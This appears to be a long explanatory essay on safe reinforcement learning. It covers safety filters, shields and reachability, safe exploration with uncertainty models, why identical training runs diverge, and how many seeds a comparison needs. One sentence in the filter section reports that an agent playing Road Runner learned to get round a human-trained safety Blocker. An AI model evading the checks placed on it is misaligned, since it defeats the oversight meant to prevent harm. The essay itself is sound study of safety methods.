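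*Reachability analysis* works backwards from harm to find every state from which the system ends in harm whatever the controller does. The remaining states form the largest possible safe set. For the braking cart, these are the states where v ≤ √(2h), which permits 2.8 m/s at 4 metres and 1 m/s at half a metre. The barrier rule with α = 1 was therefore too lax far from the wall and too strict near it.

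Few machines are simple enough for such a formula, so a computer usually has to divide the states into a grid. With 100 levels per number, a machine described by six numbers needs a trillion cells. The numerical solution is also only approximate, and Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) point out in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* that the guarantees of an earlier reachability method depend on such an approximate solution to a differential equation.

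### Filters learned from data

A designer without equations of motion can train the filter instead. Dalal and colleagues proposed a learned correction layer in 2018, in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*. A network learns from records how an action a changes a measured safety signal c at the next step:

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a

Because the prediction is linear in the action, a short formula gives the nearest action that keeps the signal within its limit. Luo and colleagues' chiller program also used learned predictions to screen its candidate actions.

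A cart that updates ten times a second would have to learn that driving at speed v shortens the distance by v/10 per step. However, a prediction of only the next step cannot show that the cart must start braking now. If the cart is moving at 4 m/s and the distance is 4 metres, the predicted distance is 3.6 metres, which looks harmless. The designer has to make the signal account for braking in advance, for instance by subtracting the stopping distance.

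Methods that learn a recovery policy account for harm further in the future. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan and colleagues (2021) use one policy to pursue the task and another to steer away from danger. A learned critic estimates the chance that a proposed action will lead to harm later, and the recovery policy takes over when that chance exceeds a threshold. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) object in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* that many physical systems have no dependable way to recover or reset.

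A safety critic also needs exposure to unsafe transitions to learn to recognize danger, as Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) observe in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*. Lipton and colleagues' fear model had the same limitation. Lim and colleagues avoid this by learning only from a policy that they assume stays in the safe set. This policy can be an existing controller with some randomness added, and it need not be good at the task. They then use Q-learning to increase returns, while a penalty keeps the new policy close to the safe one. The method's safety depends on the assumption that the original policy is safe. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that when this policy is a network that imitates safe records, it can still reach states outside them.

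### Letting the safe set grow

A filter can start out strict and relax as the agent learns about the machine. Suppose the designer knows only that the cart's brakes can slow it by somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 m/s per second. The filter has to use 0.5, which limits the cart to 1.4 m/s at 2 metres. After some gentle stops, all inside the original safe set, the agent has narrowed the range to between 0.9 and 1.1. The filter can now use 0.9, which enlarges the safe set by raising the limit at 2 metres to 1.9 m/s.

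Berkenkamp and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm that improves a policy and enlarges its safe set at the same time. They use a *Lyapunov function* V, which works like the height of a landscape with the target state at the bottom. If every step from the region below a given height leads downhill, the system never leaves that region and eventually reaches the target.

The algorithm can't check this exactly, because it doesn't have the true equations of motion. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction μ of the next state and a measure σ of its uncertainty. A state x passes the test if even a pessimistic prediction leads downhill:

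V(μ) + Lβσ < V(x)

Here β sets the level of confidence and L is the steepest slope of V. At first σ is small only near the target, so the safe set is small. The algorithm then tries the safe action whose outcome is most uncertain. Each measurement reduces σ, so more states pass the test and the safe set grows.

The researchers tested this on a simulated pendulum that a weak motor had to keep upright. They gave the program a model with too little mass and no friction. The pendulum never fell during learning, and after 50 measurements a small neural network controlled it much better than the initial policy and kept it upright over a much larger range.

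The guarantee requires an initial policy that is safe in at least part of the state space, smooth dynamics and reliable uncertainty estimates. In the experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues replaced the theoretical β with 2, because the theoretical value made learning too cautious and slow. With this change, the stated confidence applied to each state separately, not to all of them together. Checking states on a grid also becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows.

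In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) plan from the current state instead of checking every state in advance. Their controller accepts a plan only if all the trajectories predicted for it meet the constraints and end in a region known to be safe, so the agent always has a safe way to continue. They tested the method on a pendulum and a cart balancing a pole.

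The computing time of a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times the data takes a thousand times as long. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Each new measurement changes only the running totals of a few neighbouring grid cells, so adding it takes the same time however many came before.

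On a 40-by-40 grid of real Martian terrain, where the rover had to avoid slopes above 29 degrees, the new method took 0.79 seconds of computing to explore and never entered an unsafe cell. A method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and entered an unsafe cell once. However, the new method needs more measurements. It also requires a finite grid, exact knowledge of where each move leads and a known limit on how sharply safety can change between cells.

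For larger problems, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw a set of models that all fit the prior knowledge and data, and require a new policy to meet the cost limit in every one. With 30 sampled models, their agents stayed within the limit throughout training on a simulated pendulum and a cart with a pole. Agents that had to meet the limit only in the average model exceeded it on both tasks. Each run took under 90 minutes on one graphics processor.

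They also trained a real remote-controlled race car to drive round a stack of tyres. The car made 60 decisions a second, each based on 45 numbers, which is too many for a grid. They replaced the Gaussian processes with an ensemble of neural networks. Training started from recorded drives, and the car earned more reward than it had with its initial policy while staying within the cost limit.

The proofs by Vignola and colleagues cover Gaussian processes but not these networks, and they can require far more than 30 models. They also limit only the expected cost of an episode, which is weaker than a filter's guarantee for every state.

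Hashimoto and colleagues use data to build a shield that applies at every step. They look for a set of states in which some policy can remain for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. Their program starts with all acceptable states, removes those that fail this test, and repeats the test on the remaining states until none fail. It estimates the probabilities cautiously from recorded transitions. The guarantee applies to a set chosen independently of the data. If the program uses the same data to find and certify the set, as a shield that updates itself would, they claim no guarantee without a further check.

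### Training with a filter and running without one

A filter also affects what the policy learns. Suppose the cart's policy outputs a speed of 3 m/s, the filter lowers it to 2 m/s, and the training algorithm assigns the resulting reward to the original output. Training then doesn't discourage the policy from choosing 3 m/s. Alshiekh and colleagues also consider penalising the blocked action, but the trained policy may still choose unsafe actions. In both cases, they conclude that the filter has to stay on after training.

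Yang and colleagues wanted a humanoid robot to run without one. Such robots have little computing time to spare, and noise in their estimates of their own position and movement makes a filter unreliable. Their method, CBF-RL, filters actions during training in simulation and adds a penalty to the reward. For the cart, with v as the requested speed and v_safe as the filtered one, the penalty term would be

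min(αh − v, 0) + exp(−(v − v_safe)²/σ²) − 1

The first part measures how far the request breaks the barrier condition, and the rest grows with the gap between the request and what the filter allowed. With σ = 0.5, a request for 3 m/s at 2 metres scores −1 on the first part and −0.98 on the rest, while a request for 2 m/s at that distance scores zero.

To separate the effects of the filter and the penalty, Yang and colleagues trained four versions of an agent that had to reach a goal among obstacles. They tested each on 1,000 random layouts.

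| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The agent trained with only the filter came to depend on it. Without the filter, it did worse than an agent trained with no safety measures beyond the ordinary penalties for collisions. The penalty accounts for most of the safe behaviour that remained when the filter was off, since training with both raised success by only 0.8 points over training with the penalty alone. The difference was larger when the agent's motion was randomly disturbed, with 91.7% success for both and 87.6% for the penalty alone. The filter's clearer benefit came during training, when it prevented collisions and sped up learning.

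The policy transferred directly from simulation to a real humanoid, a Unitree G1. The robot steered around obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them, and it climbed 30-centimetre steps on which a robot trained without the barrier terms caught its feet and stumbled. Yang and colleagues give no failure rate for these real-world trials. In simulation, removing the filter increased failures from 10 to 73 per 1,000, so the trained policy alone is a poor substitute for a filter wherever one can run reliably.

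### How much a filter has to forbid

A common complaint is that safety filters are too cautious. The classical shield blocks any action that has any chance of leading to harm. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) note in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that this can rule out most actions. A widely used looser version permits an action if it is not much riskier than the safest one available, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on the total risk, because small risks add up over many steps.

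Heck and colleagues prove that no shield of the usual kind can guarantee such a limit and also leave every safe policy unchanged. Their example amounts to a coin toss that sends the agent into one of two rooms. Each room has a safe action and a reckless one that always ends in disaster, and the limit is a 50% chance of disaster. A policy that is reckless in only one room meets the limit, but a policy that is reckless in both always ends in disaster. When the agent acts recklessly in the first room, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the second, so it must either block a safe policy or let an unsafe one through.

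In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by requiring more information from the agent, which must divide its remaining risk allowance among the possible next states before each step. In the example, it could assign the first room a 100% risk and the second none, which averages 50%. The shield would then permit the reckless action in the first room and block it in the second. They prove that, given a range for each transition probability, their shield permits every safe policy and no unsafe one.

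The ranges come from sampled transitions, so the designer needs earlier records or a simulator. The shield is safe with a stated confidence from the start and becomes less restrictive as more samples narrow the ranges. In experiments by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, shields that treated estimated probabilities as exact could break the safety limit. Heck and colleagues instead propose a shield that starts strict and gradually permits more of the behaviour found in a log. It stays safe throughout, but may need a very large log before it permits much.

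Much of the over-caution therefore comes from missing information, and better data can reduce it. Systems with many dimensions are harder to deal with, and the usual approach is to leave most of the machine out of the model. The tank's shield ignores heating, and the humanoid's obstacle barrier treats the robot as a disc sliding across the floor. This makes the calculation easy, but the guarantee covers only the disc, so the real robot can satisfy the barrier and still fall over or hit something with an arm.

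A filter also can't prevent harm that nobody has described. In Safety Gym's easier tasks, a filter built from the official cost function would let a robot knock over a vase. A delivery robot could keep half a metre away from everyone and still park in front of a fire exit. A filter trained on a person's judgements, like the Blocker of Saunders and colleagues, can cover dangers that people recognise but can't define, though the agent playing Road Runner learned to get round it.

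A safety filter can guard against even a well-defined danger only if the sensors detect it. The humanoid located obstacles with a depth camera and represented each one as a cylinder. If the camera misses an obstacle, the barrier calculation leaves it out, and a filter would allow a step into it.

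## Why do identical training runs end in different policies?

A safety filter limits what a policy can do, but within those limits the same program can learn different behaviour each time it runs. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) compares three policies for a simulated running cheetah, trained with the same algorithm and settings but different seeds. One policy set off with a small hop, one began by walking, and one took a medium hop followed by a larger jump.

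Runs begin to differ for trivial reasons, such as different starting weights or a single random action. The differences grow because the policy's actions determine which data it learns from next.

### How small differences grow

Suppose a robot arm can pick up parts with either of two grips. Grip A earns 10 points on 70% of attempts and nothing on the rest, so it averages 7. Grip B always earns 6. The program tries each grip once, then always uses the one with the higher average so far. In 30% of runs, grip A fails on its first attempt, so its average is zero and the program never uses it again. In another 21%, it succeeds once and then fails, which lowers its average to 5. So 51% of runs settle permanently on the worse grip after at most two tries of the better one.

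Further training doesn't correct the mistake, because the program collects no more data on grip A. If every run learned from the same record of 1,000 attempts with each grip, they would all reach the same answer, almost certainly the right one. Occasional random actions would also make the program try grip A again eventually. In a larger task, finding a better strategy this way can take a very long time, because it may require a sequence of actions that the current policy rarely takes.

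Identical training runs end in different policies because chance events in the environment affect the data used for each update, and chance in the updates affects which states the agent visits. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone, 2018) calls this the cascading effect, and *Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) describes it as a closed loop.

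Early experience can also damage the network itself. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot with soft actor-critic (SAC), which adds a bonus for random behaviour to the reward. They let the robot take 100 steps, updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps alone, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered almost a million steps later.

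A milder version of the experiment tested whether the network or its data caused the poor performance. Nikishin and colleagues trained an agent with nine updates per step, instead of the usual one, and it performed poorly. They then gave its stored experience to a new agent with fresh random weights and the same settings, and the new agent improved rapidly. The first agent had collected good enough data but could no longer learn from it, which they attributed to overfitting to early data. According to *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), later research has moved towards causes that are easier to measure, such as inactive neurons and growing weights.

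Their remedy is to periodically reset some or all of the network's layers while keeping the stored experience. On a set of simulated control tasks, resets raised SAC's typical score from 501 to 656 out of 1,000 and often reduced the spread between runs. Performance drops after each reset, which could be dangerous on a physical machine, and then recovers, in some tasks within a few thousand steps.

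### What fixed data changes

In supervised learning, a network learns from a fixed set of labeled examples, so the seed affects the starting weights and the order of the examples but not which examples the network sees. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) measured the gap between runs at the 5th and 95th percentiles. In their supervised tests, the gap was never more than 5% of the possible range of scores. For PPO, it averaged 29% on 21 simulated control tasks. Image-recognition scores and returns are not directly comparable, but the difference is large.

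Reinforcement learning from fixed records also removes the loop in which a policy collects its own training data. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) tested four such methods in four simulated environments. The average variance between seeds corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 3.5 to 7.5 percentage points in the success rate.

Training runs on the same data can still produce policies that perform differently. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, four SmolVLA policies trained on the same 50 demonstrations on a real robot arm succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of ten attempts. With 200 demonstrations, the scores were 1, 3, 4 and 7.

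Once in use, a policy trained on fixed data has to act in situations that its own actions create. A slightly wrong movement leads to a slightly unfamiliar position, where the next movement may be worse. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) shows how large this effect can be in policies that imitate recorded behaviour. From one update to the next, the error on the training data changed by less than 1% of its range, while the policy's reward swung sharply.

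### A gradient that is right only on average

Policy-gradient methods add a further source of noise, because they estimate the direction of improvement from whichever actions they happen to sample. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, A and B, and a single parameter θ sets the probability of A:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

At θ = 0, each action has probability 0.5. The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p = 0.5 for A and −p = −0.5 for B. Action A earns 101 and action B earns 99. The gradient estimate from one sample is this gradient times either the reward or the reward minus a baseline.

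| Sampled action | No baseline | Baseline of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A (probability 0.5) | 101 × 0.5 = +50.5 | 1 × 0.5 = +0.5 |
| B (probability 0.5) | 99 × (−0.5) = −49.5 | (−1) × (−0.5) = +0.5 |
| Average | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Without a baseline, the gradient estimate is right on average but has the wrong sign half the time. Its standard deviation is 50, a hundred times the mean. Noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so it takes 10,000 samples to reduce the noise to the size of the mean. With a step size of 0.01, a run that samples A first raises the probability of A to 62%, while a run that samples B first lowers it to 38% and will then sample B, the worse action, more often than A.

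A baseline of 100 removes the noise completely without changing the average. Subtracting any number b shifts the estimate by −0.5b when the agent samples A and by +0.5b when it samples B, and these shifts cancel on average. They also cancel with more actions, because the actions' probabilities always add up to 1, as long as b does not depend on the action.

In a real task, the best baseline differs from state to state, so actor-critic methods use a value network to estimate a baseline for each state. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes baselines as central to making policy-gradient methods usable.

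### Longer episodes and rarer rewards

Now suppose an episode consists of T such choices, each with its own parameter, and a baseline has already reduced every reward to +1 or −1. If the algorithm weights every action by the return of the whole episode, the estimate for one parameter is ±0.5 times the sum of all T rewards. The action's own reward always contributes +0.5. Each of the other T − 1 rewards contributes +0.5 or −0.5 at random, so the noise has a standard deviation of

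0.5 √(T − 1)

There is no noise with one step, but the noise is about ten times the useful signal with 100 steps and about 32 times with 1,000. Algorithms can leave out rewards that came before an action, because the action can't affect them. This halves the variance on average, but noise from later rewards remains.

*A Study of Policy Gradient on a Class of Exactly Solvable Models* (2020) examines an agent that steps left or right without seeing its position. Each update depends only on how many steps the agent took in each direction, so the paper can treat all of training as a random process. This makes it possible to calculate the probability that a run ever reaches the best policy.

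Rare rewards also make runs diverge. Suppose the agent earns a reward only if it makes ten correct choices in a row, each between two options. If it starts by choosing at random, its chance of success is 1 in 1,024 per episode. Until it succeeds, every return and every gradient estimate is zero. About one run in ten will succeed within 108 episodes, while another one in ten will still have learned nothing after 2,350.

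Better gradient estimates would solve only part of the problem. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) plotted how reward changes with a policy's parameters. The plot was very noisy with few samples and smooth with many. But even with many samples, PPO's updates often pointed towards lower reward, because PPO maximises an approximation of the return. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) argues that the problem would be hard even with a perfect gradient, because of the shape of the objective function.

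### Estimates learned from other estimates

A value network can reduce noise by replacing distant rewards with a prediction. A typical target for the estimate of Q(s₀, a₀) adds up n real rewards and then the network's own estimate:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

Increasing n makes the target include more of the randomness of real episodes but rely less on an estimate that may be wrong.

Such errors can build up. If every one-step target is too high by 1, the final error e must satisfy e = 1 + γe, so e = 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the values end up too high by 100.

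Hussing and colleagues built a small example of how this can make learning collapse. An agent picks a number between −5 and 5, and the reward has peaks at −2 and 2. The agent learns only from stored actions between −3 and 0, and its value network overestimates the value of actions outside that range. SAC weights its bonus for random behaviour by a temperature, α. At α = 0.1, the agent mostly chose actions close to its data and found the peak at −2. At α = 0.15, its choices spread over the whole range, and the updates began to use the inflated estimates. The values spiralled upwards, and the policy drifted away from the real rewards.

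This agent couldn't collect the new data that would normally correct some of the error. Researchers call the underlying combination the "deadly triad": learning estimates from other estimates, training on data from a different policy, and using a neural network or other approximation instead of a table.

### Varying one source of randomness at a time

Nagarajan and colleagues measured how much each source of randomness contributes to the differences between runs. They trained a deep Q-network on the Atari game Breakout and gave every random choice its own seed. With all the seeds fixed, five runs produced identical networks. They then varied one source at a time, with five runs for each.

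Even the hardware introduced randomness. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. A graphics processor splits long sums among parallel units and may combine the parts in a different order each time.

| What varied between runs | Average final score | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
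|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0% |
| Order of training batches | 132.8 | 7% |
| Rounding on the graphics processor | 126.5 | 12% |
| Exploratory actions | 126.9 | 17% |
| Chance events in the game | 29.0 | 38% |
| Starting weights | 108.6 | 44% |

Rounding differences in the last digits of a sum led to different actions only after tens of thousands of steps, but by the end of training they had produced a 12% spread in scores. In every group of runs where at least one source of variation remained, the spread started small and grew during training.

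The ranking of these sources of randomness is less reliable. Each group had five runs, and for the final networks Nagarajan and colleagues report a statistically significant difference only between the starting-weights and rounding groups, and only at a lenient threshold. Batch order had the smallest effect on the final networks but, because of a single outlier, one of the largest on each run's best network. The group with chance events played a harder version of the game, which repeated the previous action a quarter of the time. That group's scores varied little in points, and widely only relative to their low average.

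Fixing every seed made these runs repeatable on one machine, like the same-seed drone runs in *GzDRL*, but the program gave different results on a second machine with different hardware and software. Fixing the seeds does not make the algorithm more reliable, because another seed can still lead to a different policy.

### Runs that fail early

Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger looked for causes of variance that engineers could remove. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, they trained an actor-critic agent to control simulated bodies from camera images. They chose the five tasks with the highest relative variance and ran 40 seeds on each. In some tasks, a few runs that failed early and never recovered caused most of the spread. On a walking task, scores averaged 769 with a standard deviation of 350, but the standard deviation would have been fairly small without the failed runs.

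Bjorck and colleagues tested the obvious explanations, the starting weights and the first random experiences, by training pairs of runs that shared both but differed in all other randomness. The scores within a pair were almost uncorrelated. The same starting weights therefore do not reliably lead to the same outcome, so it would be pointless to search for good ones. This is consistent with the Breakout result, where starting weights produced the largest spread, because that experiment showed only that changing the weights was enough to send runs in different directions.

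Bjorck and colleagues also ruled out two other explanations. Replacing some of a trained policy's actions with random ones lowered its score only gradually, so the tasks did not require extreme precision. Starting with a pretrained image network barely changed the spread.

The failed runs had a problem in the policy network's output. The network computes a number x for each joint and passes it through tanh, which keeps the command between −1 and 1. The slope of tanh, 1 − tanh²(x), is 1 at x = 0 but only about 0.0002 at x = 5. When x is far from 0, the joint receives an almost maximal command and the gradient nearly vanishes, so the network barely learns. All the runs seemed to begin in this state, and most left it, but some never did.

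The most effective single remedy was to scale the features in the network's second-to-last layer to a fixed length, which keeps x from growing too large. With this change in both the policy and value networks, the standard deviation on the walking task fell from 350 to 7, and the average score rose from 769 to 962. Two common ways to stabilise training, limiting gradient size and starting with small learning steps, barely reduced the spread and lowered the average score.

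Bjorck and colleagues then added a small penalty for large values of x and an extra image-learning exercise early in training. Four of the five tasks that still varied most had sparse rewards. For these, they extended the image exercise to the whole of training and made the value estimates less pessimistic. Together, all the changes cut the average standard deviation over 21 tasks by more than two thirds. They tested only one agent on one family of tasks, and acknowledge that other algorithms may need different remedies.

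Tanaka and Mahmood tested the idea more widely in 2026, with 100 runs on each of 59 tasks. Normalising the networks narrowed the spread for PPO, but for SAC it mostly left the spread unchanged or increased it. They used default settings throughout, so tuning might change the result for SAC.

The study also compared PPO and SAC with TD-MPC, which learns a model of the environment and uses it to plan a few steps ahead. TD-MPC's gap between low and high runs averaged 12% of the scale, compared with 20% for SAC and 29% for PPO. But on 17 of 48 tasks, even a run at TD-MPC's 95th percentile scored below 200 out of 1,000.

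### When a single update ruins a policy

A run can also go wrong after a long period of success. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) studied 600 policies for a simulated four-legged robot, saved at different stages of training with three algorithms. They made 1,000 copies of each policy and gave each copy one further update with different data. They then ran every copy from the same starting state, with no randomness in the policy or the simulator. For some policies, up to about 10% of the updates produced less than half the most common return.

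The failures were sudden. On a two-legged walker, a failing copy walked almost exactly like a successful one until it misstepped once and fell. Policies with similar average returns could differ greatly in how well they withstood an update. A one-legged hopper with a fast, leaning gait often failed after an update, while one with a slower, upright gait remained stable.

*Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) offers a partial explanation. Policy gradients tend to point in directions where the training objective curves sharply. This may be why, in earlier research, changing a policy's parameters along the gradient led to sudden drops in reward, but changing them in random directions did not.

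Rahn and colleagues also took weighted averages of the parameters of pairs of policies. The resulting policies usually worked if both originals came from the same run, even when hundreds of thousands of updates separated them, but many got almost no reward if the originals came from different runs. Each run may therefore specialise in its own family of behaviours.

To reduce the risk of sudden failure, Rahn and colleagues test each policy update before accepting it. Their program tries many next updates from the new policy, measures the returns, and rejects the new policy if its worst outcomes have become too poor. After 40 steps, this had reduced the risk more than ordinary training did. But the test requires running many policies that may fail, which is practical only in a simulator. They also advise against automatically deploying the final policy from training.

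Jabs and colleagues looked for a method that needed less computation. They replaced PPO's value network with one that predicts the whole distribution of returns, and penalised actions in states where that distribution had heavy tails. They then measured how much returns varied after a single update, using ten seeds per task.

| Simulated body | Correlation between PPO's value estimates and returns | Spread after one update: PPO | Spread with the penalty |
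|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 0.20 | 799 | 196 |
| Four-legged ant | 0.49 | 106 | 77 |
| One-legged hopper | 0.50 | 234 | 58 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.74 | 265 | 413 |

The penalty reduced the spread by about 75% for the walker and the hopper but increased it for the half-cheetah. Jabs and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps where value estimates track returns poorly, though four tasks are limited evidence for a general rule.

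The training method also matters. Evolution strategies make random changes to a network's parameters and move towards the changes that score well. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) found that networks trained this way tolerated random changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as networks trained with PPO did, depending on the measure. The tests used simple control tasks and grid worlds.

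### Making separate runs behave alike

Most of these remedies aim at similar scores, which policies can reach through different behaviour. Hussing and colleagues instead try to make the behaviour itself similar. They use the temperature α, which determines how strongly an agent prefers actions with higher estimated values:

π(a | s) ∝ exp( Q(s, a) / α )

Suppose one run estimates the values of two actions as 10 and 9, and another run estimates them as 9 and 10. At a softmax temperature of α = 0.1, each run's policy almost always chooses the action with the higher estimated value, so the two policies almost always choose different actions. At α = 10, the first policy chooses the first action 52.5% of the time and the second policy chooses it 47.5%. Hussing and colleagues prove that if α is at least the largest disagreement in values divided by κ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the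 two policies is at most 2κ. As the runs' value estimates converge, α can be lowered so that each policy chooses its highest-valued action more often.

Because a single run can't use the estimates of other runs, the method trains two value networks within each run and uses the disagreement between them as a substitute for disagreement between runs. On 18 simulated control tasks with ten seeds each, it reduced the divergence between policies from different runs about a hundredfold. With a suitable setting, average returns did not fall. The strictest setting reduced returns by about 5% with a version of SAC that also trains on data from a learned model, and by more than 10% with SAC itself.

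The model-based version of the method also reduced the variation in returns by up to 50%, but the SAC version did not, because some runs became unstable and failed to learn.

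## How large is the variation between runs, and how many runs does a result need?

Researchers comparing two algorithms have to train each one several times, because a single run may be lucky or unlucky. For years, five runs or fewer were common in deep reinforcement learning. Two papers from 2017 showed that comparisons based on so few runs can be misleading.

### One algorithm that looked like two

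In *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated half-cheetah ten times with TRPO, changing only the random seed. They randomly split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average return over training. The two curves looked like they came from different algorithms.

A t-test compares the gap between two averages with the gap that noise alone would produce. Averaged over all of training, the test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. Taken at face value, this p-value means that noise alone would produce a gap this large about once in 600 comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) reported the same result as part of a broader study.

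The half-cheetah result is an extreme case. When Islam and colleagues did the same with a one-legged hopper, they found no significant difference (p = 0.18). There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and a single split can't show how often the groups differ significantly. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured this by repeatedly drawing pairs of groups from 42 runs of one algorithm. With five runs per group, a t-test set to allow 5% false alarms gave slightly more than 5%, and the bootstrap, another common test, gave about 10%. At a 10% rate, a researcher who tries ten useless ideas has a 65% chance of finding at least one that seems to work.

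Some common practices made false alarms more likely. Henderson and colleagues found papers that reported only the best few of their runs, and Islam and colleagues found public code with a function that searches for the best seed. Results also depended on the implementation. With the same network and settings, three public versions of TRPO had average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on the half-cheetah task.

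### Working out the number of runs

Too few runs can also hide a real improvement. Colas and colleagues show how to calculate this risk, using two versions of an actor-critic algorithm called DDPG. One version explores by adding noise to its actions, the other by adding noise to the network's parameters. After five runs each on the half-cheetah, their average returns were 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The difference between the averages is 1,382, and its standard error with N runs of each version is

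√(1341²/N + 990²/N)

With N = 5, the standard error is 745, so the measured difference of 1,382 is 1.85 standard errors. To be significant in the expected direction under the t-test, it would have to be about 1.88. Even if the true difference is 1,382, noise will push the measured value below this threshold 51% of the time.

With ten runs of each version, the standard error falls to 527, so the difference is 2.62 standard errors. The threshold for significance drops to 1.74 standard errors, and the chance of missing the difference is 19%. Colas and colleagues then trained ten policies with each version and found a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0037).

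The least reliable input to this calculation is the standard deviation, which is estimated from a few pilot runs. An estimate from five runs tends to be too low. Suppose the true standard deviation is 1 and the researcher wants to detect a difference of 0.9. The researcher needs 17 runs, but would calculate only 7 if the pilot runs gave a standard deviation of 0.6. Colas and colleagues therefore recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and then more runs than the calculation gives.

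A rule of thumb gives similar answers. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ in either direction, each algorithm needs about

n ≈ 16 (σ/δ)²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. The figures in *What Broke & Why* follow this pattern. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds, confirming a 5-point gain takes 16 runs of each method, a 3-point gain takes 44 and a 2-point gain about 99. The paper notes that many published gains are about 2 points.

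### Summaries across many tasks

Few research groups have enough computing time for 99 runs. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games took over 1,000 days of graphics-processor time. They looked for ways to learn more from three to ten runs.

The main test in "Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" ran five algorithms 100 times each on a benchmark of 26 Atari games, with only two to three hours of play allowed per game. It then drew small random subsets of the runs to simulate the results a typical paper might report. Most papers gave the median across games of the average score, scaled so that random play scores 0 and a human scores 1. This median varied so much that a reliable comparison needed 50 to 100 runs. It was also biased.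 One algorithm's expected median shifted by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100, while its average lead over a rival was only 0.08.

Agarwal and colleagues instead recommend the *interquartile mean*, which pools the scores from all runs and games, discards the top and bottom quarters, and averages the rest. Very high scores on one game can't dominate it, as they can an ordinary mean. It also uses half of the scores, while a median depends on only the middle one or two.

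They also recommend giving an interval with every summary. The *stratified bootstrap* picks runs at random within each game, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original experiment had. It then recalculates the summary, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recalculated summaries form the interval.

This advice seems to conflict with Colas and colleagues' warning against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs, but they were comparing algorithms on a single task, where ten runs give ten scores rather than the 260 that come from ten runs on each of 26 games. Even so, Agarwal and colleagues found that the bootstrap intervals were too narrow with only three runs per game. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons, but advises checking the distribution of scores first, because a t-interval needs less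 data when its assumptions hold.

With these tools, Agarwal and colleagues re-examined published claims:

- On the 26-game benchmark, an algorithm called CURL had appeared to beat an older one called DER. CURL's developers had reported the best score reached during training, while DER's score came from the end. Scored in CURL's way, DER did far better than CURL.
- On the full set of Atari games, the intervals of M-IQN and Rainbow overlapped heavily, although M-IQN's developers had claimed an improvement.
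- On six simulated control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were supposed to improve on.
- On Procgen, a set of 16 games with varying levels, several claimed improvements had only a 50–70% chance of beating the older method on a randomly chosen game. A coin toss would be right half the time.

Overlapping intervals do not prove that two algorithms perform equally well. They mean that the published runs were too few to tell.

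### What an average leaves out

Suppose a steady algorithm scores 90 in every run, and a fragile one scores 100 in nine runs out of ten and 0 in the tenth. Both have a mean of 90. The interquartile mean is 90 for the steady algorithm but 100 for the fragile one, because it excludes the bottom quarter of runs, where all the failures fall. A summary that works well for comparing algorithms can therefore hide failures that matter to someone who has to use the result.

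Luo and colleagues retrained their chiller controller every day. If one retraining in ten failed, the building would get a bad controller about three times a month. The building's owner needs to know how often training fails and how bad the failures are, unless they can test each new policy before using it.

A few runs often fail to reveal the problem at all. If 10% of runs fail, the chance that five runs include no failure is

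0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

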